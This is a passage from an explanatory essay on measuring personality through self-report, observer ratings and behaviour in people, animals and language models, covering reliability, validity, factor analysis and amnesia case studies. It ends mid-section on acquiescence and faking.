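# Self-report, observer ratings and behaviour as measures of personality in people, animals and language models

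## Three ways to measure a trait

Personality psychology studies how people differ. Its basic unit is the trait, a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way that varies between individuals. Being loud for one evening isn't a trait because it doesn't last, and breathing isn't one because everyone does it to the same degree. Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they infer it, mostly by asking people about themselves, asking others who know them, or recording what they do. Researchers have since applied these methods to animals and, more recently, to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

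### Talkativeness as an example

All three methods can measure talkativeness. A psychologist can ask a woman named Ana how far she agrees with the statement "I am talkative", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The psychologist can ask a friend of Ana's to rate the same statement about her. The psychologist can also count the words Ana says over a few days, using a recorder she carries.

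The usual device for this is the electronically activated recorder, which the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues developed. It switches on at intervals through the day. One schedule in the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Personality Data* is 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. Researchers transcribe the clips, count the words with software and scale the count up to a whole day, according to The Psychologist. Clips on the 30-second schedule cover one twenty-fifth of the time, so 500 recorded words become an estimate of 12,500 a day. That would make Ana a fairly ordinary talker. *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) put the average at 11,950 words a day for men and 13,349 for women, with individuals ranging from under 100 to over 120,000.

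Suppose Ana answers 4, her friend answers 5, and the recording gives a count of 12,500 words. Both ratings suggest she is talkative, but her word count is slightly below the average for women. The three numbers can all be accurate because they measure different things.

Ana's 4 shows what she believes about herself, or at least what she was willing to tell a psychologist that day. She has never counted her words. In *Personality Reported*, Shchebetenko lists what may influence an answer like hers. The psychologist hopes it comes from a rough mental summary of how much she talks, but it could also come from one memorable evening, the people she compares herself with, what others have told her, or how much she likes the idea of being talkative. If Ana grew up in a quiet family, 12,500 words may seem like a lot to her.

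Her friend's rating of 5 reflects the friend's impression of Ana, which is based on the times the friend was with her. If they mostly meet at parties, the friend has seen Ana at her most talkative.

The 12,500 describes Ana's speech on the days she wore the recorder. It is the closest of the three measures to her actual conduct, but it isn't the trait either. She may have had a sore throat that week, or she may be a teacher whose job requires hours of talking, so the count needs interpretation. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, psychologists know that phone records reveal something about personality only because those records vary with how the phones' owners, and people who know them, describe the owners' personalities.

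Shchebetenko distinguishes four things that are easily confused: particular stretches of behaviour, the regularity across them, someone's belief about the person, and the report that expresses that belief. A trait is usually defined as the regularity. The recorder samples the behaviour. Ana and her friend each report a belief, and psychologists have to find out how well each belief matches the regularity.

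A self-report is an agent's own answers to questions about what it is like or what it would do. An observer rating is someone else's judgment of the agent's traits. A behavioural measure is a score that researchers take from what the agent does, either in ordinary life, as with the recorder, or in a set task, such as a filmed conversation with a stranger. If a psychologist asks Ana what she would do if her neighbour's house caught fire, her answer is a self-report even though it describes behaviour, and she may act differently in an actual fire.

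### From answers to a score

Psychologists rarely rely on a single statement. They use an inventory, a standard questionnaire whose item answers combine into trait scores. Most inventories in current research measure the Big Five, the most used set of human traits:

- openness: curiosity, imagination, interest in art and ideas
- conscientiousness: order, persistence, reliability
- extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy
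- agreeableness: compassion, respect, trust in others
- neuroticism: a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and changeable moods

Each of these broad traits covers several narrower ones, called facets. Talkativeness belongs to sociability, which is a facet of extraversion. A broad trait score predicts many behaviours weakly, while a narrow one is better at predicting the few behaviours that closely match it. Asking only whether Ana is talkative would therefore predict her word count better than asking about her energy and leadership as well.

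Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, present a typical inventory. It has 60 short items, all of which complete the phrase "I am someone who...", and the respondent marks each from 1 to 5. (They relabel neuroticism "negative emotionality", because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis, and openness "open-mindedness", because many people take "openness" to mean being sociable.) Four of the items make up the sociability scale. Here is how Ana might answer them:

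| Item | Keying | Ana's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | normal | 4 | 4 |
| Tends to be quiet | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Is sometimes shy, introverted | reverse | 4 | 2 |
| Is talkative | normal | 4 | 4 |

Two of the items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait. The scorer first subtracts the answers to these two from 6, so that 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and 3 stays the same. Ana's four values then add up to 14, and their average, 3.5, is her sociability score. The extraversion score works the same way with twelve items, these four and eight more for assertiveness and energy.

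The reversed items correct for acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with statements regardless of their content. A respondent who marks "agree a little" for everything claims to be both talkative and quiet. On the sociability scale, this person's 4s count as 4, 2, 2 and 4, which average to 3, the exact midpoint. The effect cancels out only if the scale has equal numbers of normal and reversed items. The openness scale in the older version of the same inventory had eight normal items and two reversed ones, so the same respondent would score 3.6 and look mildly open-minded just from a habit of agreeing.

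A score of 3.5 has no natural unit, so it is informative only when compared with other people's scores on the same scale. Calculating the scores does not show how much of the difference between them is measurement error (reliability) or whether the scale reflects sociability at all (validity).

### What a correlation means

Ana's self-rating runs from 1 to 5 and her word count runs into the thousands, so nobody can subtract one from the other to see whether they agree. What psychologists do instead is measure many people both ways and ask whether those who come out high on one measure also come out high on the other. The correlation, written *r*, puts a number on this. For each person, take the distance from the group's average on each measure, in units of that measure's standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average). Multiply the person's two distances together, then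 average these products over everyone:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x_i} z_{y_i}$$

If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is *r*. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that scores on the two measures fall exactly on an upward-sloping straight line, and 0 means that a straight line doesn't help to predict one measure from the other.

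Suppose a large group is split into a more talkative and a less talkative half, once by self-report and once by word count. Of 100 people in the upper half on self-report, 50 would also be in the upper half on word count if the correlation were zero, about 53 if it were .10, about 60 if it were .30 and about 67 if it were .50. These figures come from a rule of thumb, 50 + 100*r*/3, that Funder and Ozer (2019) give in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* for scores that vary continuously. A better-known rule divides by 2 instead of 3 and gives 55, 65 and 75, but it treats both measures as two-way categories, such as drug or no drug and alive or dead. For comparison, height and weight correlate at .44 among American adults.

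So a correlation of .30 leaves plenty of exceptions. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling correlations of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large, and reportedly regretted it later. Funder and Ozer object that such labels are meaningless without a stated comparison. They also object to squaring a correlation of .30 and concluding that it "explains only 9%" of the variation. Their counterexample is a game in which a player tosses a five-cent and a ten-cent coin and keeps each one that lands heads. The coins correlate with the winnings at about .45 and .89, a ratio of one to two, which matches their values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that the ten-cent coin matters four times as much.

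A correlation of .30 is large by the standards of psychology. That label makes sense when a trait score predicts something with many other causes, such as income or health, but not when two measures are both supposed to capture talkativeness. Two such measures that correlate at .30 rank people quite differently, and anyone who substitutes one for the other will often be wrong about individuals.

A correlation also doesn't depend on overall level, so *r* would not change if everyone in the group rated themselves a full point too high. Computing a correlation across people requires a group of individuals who differ from one another, so Ana's numbers alone are not enough.

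### What self-report needs and the other methods don't

To answer "I am talkative", Ana draws on what psychologists call her self-concept, her stored general beliefs about what she is like. Chen and Critcher (2025), in *Self and Identity*, describe a "working self-concept", the part of a person's self-knowledge that is active at a given moment, which shifts with the setting. Someone may know that she is shy with authority figures and assertive with close friends. Which of these comes to mind may depend on whether she fills in the questionnaire after a meeting with her boss or after dinner with friends.

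She might also have no existing belief about how talkative she is, and form one from what she remembers when asked. Either way, her answer draws on information she holds about herself. Without that information she could still circle a number, but she would have to base it on something else, such as what people in general are like or which answer sounds good.

The other two methods don't require the subject to have a self-concept. A friend who rates Ana needs a concept of Ana, but Ana's self-concept affects the rating only through her behaviour. Recording her behaviour requires no concept of anyone. Parents can say whether their one-year-old is noisier than other children, for example, and a recorder can count the child's babbling, but the child can't complete an inventory.

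### Animals and language models

Animals cannot describe their own personalities, and unlike one-year-olds they will never learn to. Researchers therefore have to rely on observer ratings and behaviour, with no self-report to compare them with. For example, a keeper who has worked with a group of chimpanzees for years can rate how sociable each one is, and a researcher can time how long each spends near the others.

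Language models pose a different difficulty, which takes some background to explain. A language model is a system that developers train to continue text by having it predict what comes next in an enormous number of documents. People wrote most of those documents, so predicting well includes continuing the words of many different kinds of speaker. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with a set manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. A persona is any character the model plays, by default or on instruction. Researchers use the word loosely, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. The default persona is the helpful assistant produced by post-training, but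 a user can replace it with a one-sentence instruction, such as asking the model to write as a burnt-out employee. The model can also move away from the default persona without being asked to, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call persona drift. Within a session, meaning one conversation with the model, the model produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so everything earlier in the session can affect what comes next.

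All three kinds of measurement are easy to carry out on a language model. For self-report, a researcher can paste "I am someone who is talkative" into a session, ask for a number from 1 to 5, and get one. For observer ratings, users can rate how talkative the model seems, and so can a machine judge, a second language model used to rate the first one's outputs. For behaviour, the researcher can count the words in the model's replies.

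The word count measures the text that the model produced for those particular requests, and a user's rating records the user's impression. It is less clear what the self-report measures. When Ana circles 4, a psychologist can assume that she has a self-concept and then ask how accurate it is, but a language model that returns a 4 may not have one. The model learned from a great deal of text in which people describe themselves, and that alone could be enough to produce a fluent and plausible answer.

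It is also less clear whom a language model's answers describe. If the same model is asked to play a burnt-out employee, it will fill in the inventory again, perhaps with quite different scores. Even within one persona, the format matters. If all 60 items are given in a single session, the model's answer to "is talkative" continues a text that already contains its answers to "is outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be quiet", and the three may agree only because the earlier answers influenced the later ones. Giving each item in a separate session would remove that influence. A trait is something on which individuals differ, so a researcher studying a language model first has to decide whether the individual is the model, the persona or the session.

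## How a measure is judged: reliability and validity

Ana scored 3.5 on the sociability scale. If she filled it in again next week she might score 3.25 or 3.75 without having changed at all. Psychologists describe this with a simple model, in which an observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average Ana would get if she could take the same test over and over, each time with no memory of the last. The error is the difference between that average and her score on one occasion. The word "true" is slightly misleading because, as Revelle and Condon point out in *Reliability from α to ω*, a true score is only an expected value. If Ana exaggerates her sociability by half a point every time, that half point is part of her true score.

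In a group of people, the errors are unrelated to the true scores, so their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

$$r_{xx} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(E)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

If the true scores have a variance of 0.64 and the errors a variance of 0.16, reliability is 0.64/0.80, or .80. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, so Ana's score of 3.5 could easily have been 3.1 or 3.9.

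Nobody can observe *T* or *E*, but two measurements of the same people are enough to estimate the ratio. Suppose everyone gets two scores, *T* + *E*₁ and *T* + *E*₂, whose errors are independent and have equal variance. The two scores have only *T* in common, so the correlation between them equals Var(*T*)/Var(*X*), which is the reliability.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Revelle and Condon give the example of an ability test that works well on a random sample of young adults but much less well at a selective college, where everyone has high ability. With the numbers above, reliability would fall to .50 in a group with a true variance of only 0.16, even though the test and its errors are the same.

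### Repeating the measurement

A researcher can repeat a measurement with other items, on another day or with another rater. Each choice exposes a different kind of error.

Using other items requires only one sitting, because the researcher can treat every item in an inventory as a small test of its own. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. In its standardized form, which puts all items on the same spread, it depends only on the number of items *n* and the average correlation between them, *r̄*:

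$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\bar r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of .30 give 3/(1 + 2.7), or about .81.

The same arithmetic predicts what happens when a researcher lengthens a test. If a test has reliability *r* and the researcher makes it *k* times as long with similar items, the new reliability is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it in adjacent articles in 1910, according to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of .60 raises its reliability to .75. Longer tests are more reliable because the true parts of the items all move a person's total in the same direction, while independent errors partly cancel.

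A scale can have a high alpha just because it is long. A hundred items that correlate with each other at only .05 give an alpha of .84, so a high alpha doesn't show that the items have much in common.

Alpha treats the quirks of single items, such as a word that some people misread, as error. It does not treat Ana's mood that day as error, because her mood affects all her answers together. Revelle and Condon report alphas of .83 to .87 for ten items about current anxiety, but the scores correlated at only .36 to .39 with scores two days later. Anxiety comes and goes, so the items may have worked well, but those alphas would not have shown that they measured a lasting trait. An impulsivity scale in the same tutorial showed the opposite pattern, with an alpha of only .51 but a correlation of .70 between scores two to four weeks apart.

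Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores on two occasions. Passing moods count as error. The gap has to be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough that their personality hasn't changed, and many researchers settle on about two weeks. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, gave 416 people the inventory twice, 13 days apart. The HEXACO covers six broad traits, similar to the Big Five plus one for honesty and humility. The median retest correlation was .88 for the broad traits, .81 for their facets and .65 for single items.

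Henry and colleagues then compared these figures with an earlier study of 2,863 pairs, in which one person filled in the inventory and someone else rated that person. Facets with higher retest reliability tended to show better agreement between the two people (a rank correlation of .69). The alphas from the 416 people were almost unrelated to agreement (−.07). For example, the sincerity facet had an alpha of .83 but an agreement of only .20, while unconventionality had an alpha of .54 and an agreement of .36. Alphas from the earlier study correlated with agreement at .52, but that fell to .24 once the researchers controlled for retest reliability. So a researcher who can obtain only one of the two statistics should probably choose retest reliability. A retest still won't detect Ana's exaggeration if she exaggerates by the same amount both times.

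For observer ratings, the error of interest is disagreement between raters. Reliability is usually measured with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated. Suppose one friend rates three people 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation between their ratings is 1, because it ignores the difference in overall level. An intraclass correlation that counts this difference as error is .67. The right choice depends on how the ratings are collected and used. The difference in level doesn't affect comparisons between people if both friends rate everyone, but it does if each person is rated by only one friend. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, distinguish six versions for this reason.

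Some versions give the reliability of a single rater's scores, and others give the reliability of the average across several raters. In the *Reliability and Validity of a Dog Personality and Unwanted Behavior Survey*, the figures for aggressiveness were .81 for one rater and .90 for the average. The Spearman-Brown formula, which works for added raters as it does for added items, also gives .90 for two raters. Averaging can't remove an error that the raters share, such as one caused by a false rumour they have both heard about Ana.

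### Correcting a correlation for error

Measurement error makes correlations smaller. Random errors in two measures don't go together, so they add to the spread of each without adding to what the measures share. Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904. According to Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, he was then a former army officer still in graduate school. His correction for attenuation estimates the correlation between the true scores from the observed correlation and the two reliabilities:

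$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Laboratory tasks often have low reliabilities. Suppose a task with a reliability of .40 correlates at .20 with an inventory whose reliability is .80. Corrected for the unreliability of both measures, the correlation is .20/√(.40 × .80), or about .35. Even if the true scores correlated perfectly, we would expect these two measures to correlate at only about .57.

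The correction made the statistician Karl Pearson angry. Pearson had found that siblings correlated at about .5 in mental as well as physical characteristics, and Traub recounts that Spearman corrected the figure for mental ability to .8. Pearson replied that the formula was clearly wrong because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. Spearman answered that chance in small samples could produce such values, and that one should then report 1.

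Brown objected, more seriously, that errors might not be independent. Spearman conceded that someone who is ill during both tests will have linked errors, but said the researcher should design a better experiment. The same problem arises when Ana fills in two questionnaires in one sitting. Her mood could raise the correlation between them, and the correction would raise it further.

The result also depends on using the right reliabilities. If the task's reliability was really .60 and the researcher used .40, the corrected correlation should have been .29 instead of .35. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction does not improve the measures themselves. Anyone who uses this inventory to predict this task is still working with a correlation of .20.

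### What makes a test valid

A measure can be reliable, meaning consistent, but not valid, because it is inaccurate or measures the wrong thing. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, and we can find its error by checking it against a standard weight. There is no such standard for checking a sociability questionnaire, since a friend's opinion or a word count needs as much interpretation as the questionnaire does.

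Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate a test when there is no standard to compare it with. They called a postulated attribute, such as anxiety proneness, a construct. A theory of the construct predicts what it should and shouldn't be related to, and they called this web of predictions a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that the network's predictions support interpreting it as a measure of the construct.

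They imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety proneness or academic ambition. If it also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. No single correlation is enough to establish what the test measures, and the network can change as results come in. If a prediction fails, the test, the other measure or the theory may be wrong.

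In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that this confuses what validity is with how people find out about it. For a test to be valid for an attribute, they require only that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores.

A thermometer shows the difference between these views. For Cronbach and Meehl, it became an accepted measure as its readings first roughly matched people's sense of warmth, then proved more regular than that sense, and finally fit into a theory of heat. On the causal view, it measures temperature because heat makes mercury expand, and it would do so even if nobody had ever correlated its readings with anything. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. For Ana's questionnaire, that means finding out how she gets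 from reading "I am talkative" to answering 4.

The causal definition is clearer, but it is hard to apply to traits. If sociability is only a name for a regularity in what Ana does, it is not obvious that it causes anything. One could reply that years of talking a lot led her to believe she is talkative, and that this belief led her to answer 4, though many other things could have influenced her answer along the way. A language model that has learned from human writing might reproduce the correlations found in human questionnaires, but under this definition the test would be valid only if a trait of the model produced its answers.

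Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, includes the social consequences of using a test in its validity, whereas Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test with harmful uses can still be valid. In practice, most evidence for validity is still correlational, so it matters a great deal which correlations researchers collect.

### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. They measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations to separate the effects of trait and method.

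One of their data sets covers 124 first-year students of clinical psychology. The students rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Here are two of the 22 traits, with reliabilities in brackets where available:

| | Assertive, by teammates | Cheerful, by teammates | Assertive, by self | Cheerful, by self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, by teammates | (.82) | | | |
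| Cheerful, by teammates | .37 | (.76) | | |
| Assertive, by self | .46 | .36 | – | |
| Cheerful, by self | .09 | .24 | .23 | – |

Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate, which is called convergent validity. Students' self-ratings and their teammates' ratings of them correlate at .46 for assertiveness and .24 for cheerfulness. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits, which is called discriminant validity. Assertiveness meets this standard, since .46 is the highest correlation in the table, but cheerfulness does not. Teammates' ratings of cheerfulness correlate more strongly with students' self-ratings of assertiveness (.36) than with their self-ratings of cheerfulness (.24).

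A method effect is a correlation between measures that arises because they share a method. Teammates' ratings of the two traits correlate at .37. When the measures of the two traits come from different sources, the correlations are .36 and .09, an average of about .22. The difference suggests that teammates let a general impression influence both ratings, although with 124 students and only two traits, the difference could be due to chance.

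Campbell and Fiske also reanalyse an older study with a clearer result. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74. The ratings had reliabilities of .82 and .80, and Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the correlation to about .91, so the children were hardly distinguishing the two traits. Their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test's reliability was low, at .28, but the same correction raises this correlation only to about .27.

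Low convergence doesn't show which measure is at fault. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, describe an experiment that tested guppies' boldness in three ways. The fish's behaviour in an open arena correlated with how soon they emerged from a shelter, but neither correlated with their response to an unfamiliar object. The experimenter concluded that the object test should not be used to measure boldness in guppies. That may be right, but the arena and shelter tests are also the most alike, so a shared method could explain the correlation between them.

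### Factor analysis and the habit of agreeing

With 60 items there are 1,770 correlations, too many to read one by one. Factor analysis summarizes them by looking for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce all the correlations. An item's loading shows how strongly it is related to a factor. If one factor explains everything that two items share, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of .7 and .6 imply a correlation of .42. In a Big Five inventory, researchers expect five main factors, with the talkativeness item loading mostly on extraversion.

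Factor analysis can also reveal problems that alpha does not detect. Revelle and Condon's ten anxiety items had an alpha of .83 in a sample of 3,032 people. "Anxious" and "tense" correlated at .57, and "confident" and "content" at .61, but "anxious" was essentially uncorrelated with "confident". A factor common to all ten items accounted for only about 55% of the variance in total scores. Revelle and Condon attribute much of the rest to whether an item describes anxiety or its absence. Some of it may reflect a real difference in what the items measure, since a person can feel anxious and confident at once.

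A factor shows that items go together, but not why. Imagine an inventory for an invented trait, made of four unrelated statements that all count in the same direction. Five respondents ignore the content and differ only in how readily they agree, apart from a little noise:

| Respondent | Likes the sound of rain | Is good with maps | Prefers tea to coffee | Remembers dreams | Average | Average if the last two are reversed |
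|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 2.75 |

The items correlate at .86 on average, which gives a standardized alpha of about .96. A factor analysis would show one strong factor. If the respondents still have this habit next month, test-retest reliability will also be high. But the statements have nothing in common, and the scores measure only acquiescence.

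Reverse-keyed items would reveal the habit. If "prefers coffee to tea" and "forgets dreams" replaced the last two statements, the same answers would give everyone an average near 3, as the last column shows, and alpha would become negative.

Acquiescence can produce a high alpha even when it is weaker than in the invented respondents. If it makes up 30% of the variance in each answer and the rest is noise, the average correlation between items is .30, and ten same-keyed items have an alpha of .81. The ten items earlier had the same alpha, so a researcher can't tell from alpha alone which kind of scale it came from.

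### Comparing two groups

To compare people with some other group, researchers need to know whether the inventory works the same way in both. One check is factor congruence, which compares an item's loadings *a* in one group with its loadings *b* in the other:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2}}$$

Congruence is 1 when two groups have identical patterns of loadings, and researchers commonly treat values above about .95 as showing the same factor. Values somewhat below that can hide large differences. Loadings of .8, .4, .8, .4 in one group and .4, .8, .4, .8 in the other still give .80, although the strong and weak items have changed places. Reverse-keyed items make the check more demanding. If two normal items load at .7 and two reversed ones at −.7 among people who read the content, but all four load at .7 among people who simply agree, the congruence is 0.

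Measurement invariance is a stricter condition: people with the same level of the trait should be expected to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. For a single item, researchers can write the answer as

$$x = a + bt + e$$

where *t* is the trait, *b* the loading, *a* the expected answer when *t* is zero, and *e* the error. They check first whether the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, then whether the loadings *b* match, and then whether the starting points *a* match. Language models have failed checks of this kind against human samples.

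Matching loadings are not enough for comparing group averages. Suppose people from quiet families, like Ana, call themselves talkative at a lower word count than people from loud families, so that *a* is 3.5 in their group and 3.0 in the other. Even if the loadings are identical and the congruence is 1, the quiet-family group will average half a point higher when both groups talk the same amount.

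## How people answer questions about themselves

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps. To rate the statement "I am talkative", for example, a person has to understand it, retrieve relevant information, form a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the numbers on the scale.

Each step can lead people with the same habits to different answers. Ana may take "talkative" to mean good company, while her brother takes it to mean someone who won't stop talking. If she remembers both a lively dinner and a meeting where she said nothing, she has to decide how much each counts. At the end she may hesitate between 4 and 5, or pick the number she would like a psychologist to see. Respondents who are bored by the time they reach the fortieth item may also skip steps, circling a number without retrieving any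 memories.

### Remembered episodes or a stored summary

*A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) describes two theories of the retrieval step. On the computational view, Ana recalls times when she talked a lot or a little and works out an answer from them. On the abstraction view, she looks up a general conclusion about herself that she drew and stored long ago. If she works out her answer, it should vary with the times she happens to recall. A stored conclusion should give much the same answer every time, but that answer will be wrong if she has changed since she last revised the conclusion.

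Experiments with healthy people favour the idea that they answer from a stored summary. Klein and Loftus asked people whether a trait word described them, then asked them to recall an occasion when they had shown that trait. If the judgment had already brought such occasions to mind, people should have recalled one faster than after a control task, but they didn't. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004) add in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits* that people answer five to six seconds faster when they can look up a summary than when they have none for that trait and must work from episodes. Looking up a summary does seem to activate memories of exceptions, so "usually friendly" brings back times when the person was unfriendly.

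Critics replied that the experiments might not be sensitive enough to detect memories of events that people retrieved only briefly. Healthy people can draw on both episodic memory (memory for particular events in one's life) and semantic memory (general knowledge, such as what a piano is), so it is hard to show that they use only one. Amnesia can separate the two because it often destroys episodic memory and leaves semantic memory largely intact.

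A motorcycle accident in 1981 left a patient known as K.C. unable to recall anything he had ever done. The psychologist Endel Tulving (1993) asked him twice which trait adjectives on a list described him. His two sets of answers agreed 78% of the time, and his answers agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73% of the time. The accident had also changed his personality. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before it, and as friendly but rather reserved afterwards. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) report in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that his ratings matched his mother's view of his present personality, not his past one. He had apparently learned what he was now like without being able to remember anything he had done since the accident.

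The percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. A man and his mother who both favour flattering adjectives will agree on many of them, whatever he is like. Klein and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of D.B., a 78-year-old man with brain damage from loss of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. Given 24 cue words such as "river" and "lonely", he could not recall one real event from his life, whereas two healthy people of about his age recalled an event for every word. His general knowledge had suffered too, though less. He correctly answered 42% of questions about the facts of his own life, compared with 92% for the healthy pair.

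D.B. then rated himself on 60 trait adjectives, from "not at all" to "definitely", and again a week later. His two sets of ratings correlated at .69, compared with .74 for the healthy pair. His ratings correlated at .64 with his daughter's ratings of him, compared with .62 for the healthy parents and their children. These correlations are across the 60 traits, not across people. The .64 therefore means that the traits D.B. rated high in himself tended to be the ones his daughter rated high in him.

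Klein and colleagues correlated D.B.'s self-ratings with the other two children's ratings of their own parents to find out how much of the .64 came from a shared preference for nice words. The average correlation was .30, so a good part of the agreement would have appeared with almost any parent, but more than half was specific to D.B. He also admitted to 14 undesirable traits, including being prejudiced and ungrateful. His ratings of his daughter correlated at only .23 with her self-ratings, compared with .61 for the healthy parents, so it is unlikely that he was simply good at guessing what people are like.

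The cases of K.C. and D.B. show that a person can describe his traits without recalling episodes. Healthy people may still use episodes, and the cases don't quite prove that the answers come from a stored summary. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such patients might instead imagine a situation, notice how they feel inclined to react, and take that as a sign of what they are usually like. D.B. could do this for himself but not for his daughter.

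### Reliable and out of date

*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) describes a patient whose answers are harder to explain that way. K.R., a 76-year-old former school guidance counsellor, had advanced Alzheimer's disease. She could not name a pencil and sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. She scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function, on which any score below 23 is abnormal.

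The researchers read her a list of traits and asked whether each described her, yes or no. They repeated this two weeks later. Her daughter and a caregiver at her assisted living facility rated her on the same traits. Her family said the illness had changed her personality dramatically, so the researchers also asked her daughter and son-in-law to rate her as she was before she became ill.

| K.R.'s self-ratings compared with | Correlation |
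|---|---|
| her own self-ratings two weeks apart | .86 |
| her daughter's ratings of her now | .31 |
| her caregiver's ratings of her now | −.11 |
| her daughter's ratings of her before the illness | .59 |
| her son-in-law's ratings of her before the illness | .79 |

K.R. described herself very consistently, but as the person her family remembered rather than as she was now. The caregiver seems to have been a reasonable judge of character, since his ratings of two other residents correlated at .72 and .53 with their own. K.R. had known him for two and a half years but had not learned what he was like. Her ratings of him correlated at only .34 from one occasion to the next and at .18 with his view of himself. She still knew her daughter's personality, with a correlation of .65. Klein and colleagues conclude that she had kept her knowledge of people, including herself, but could no longer update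 it. If she had been imagining her own reactions, she should have described her current self, unless the illness had also distorted her imagination.

The evidence is limited because K.R. is only one patient and her relatives described her from memory, perhaps kindly. The study also lacks the check that Klein and colleagues made for D.B., so a flattering picture shared by K.R. and her family could partly explain the .59 and .79.

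But other patients show the same pattern. *Who Are You?* followed seven people whose brain damage prevented them from forming new memories. They filled in a Big Five inventory repeatedly over a year and gave stable answers. These differed from their caregivers' ratings of them at the time, but were closer to the caregivers' ratings of how they had been before the injury. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* found that patients with one of two forms of dementia that severely impair self-awareness rated their current empathy close to the level their relatives remembered from before the illness.

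It is unclear why K.C. could update his self-view and these seven patients could not. The seven had damage to the medial temporal lobe, and K.C. had lost almost all of his hippocampus, which is in the same region. A review, *Personal semantic memory*, concludes that people can learn new things about their traits without that region, which fits K.C. but not the others. People can also lose knowledge of their own traits. *Autobiographical memory unknown* describes a man who, after two strokes, could accurately rate another person's traits but not his own, past or present.

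For measurement, K.R. is the most useful of these cases. Her retest correlation of .86 over two weeks shows only that she drew on the same stored view of herself both times, although a figure that high would normally count in a questionnaire's favour. Healthy people do revise their self-views, but nobody knows how promptly, and a man who was shy at school may keep calling himself shy for some years after he stops behaving that way.

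### Agreeing, looking good and faking

Respondents with accurate, current self-knowledge can also give answers that don't reflect it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, probably arises at several steps in answering. Reading "I am talkative" prompts Ana to search for times when she talked, and she will find some. If she is tired or unsure, agreeing is also the easy way to finish.

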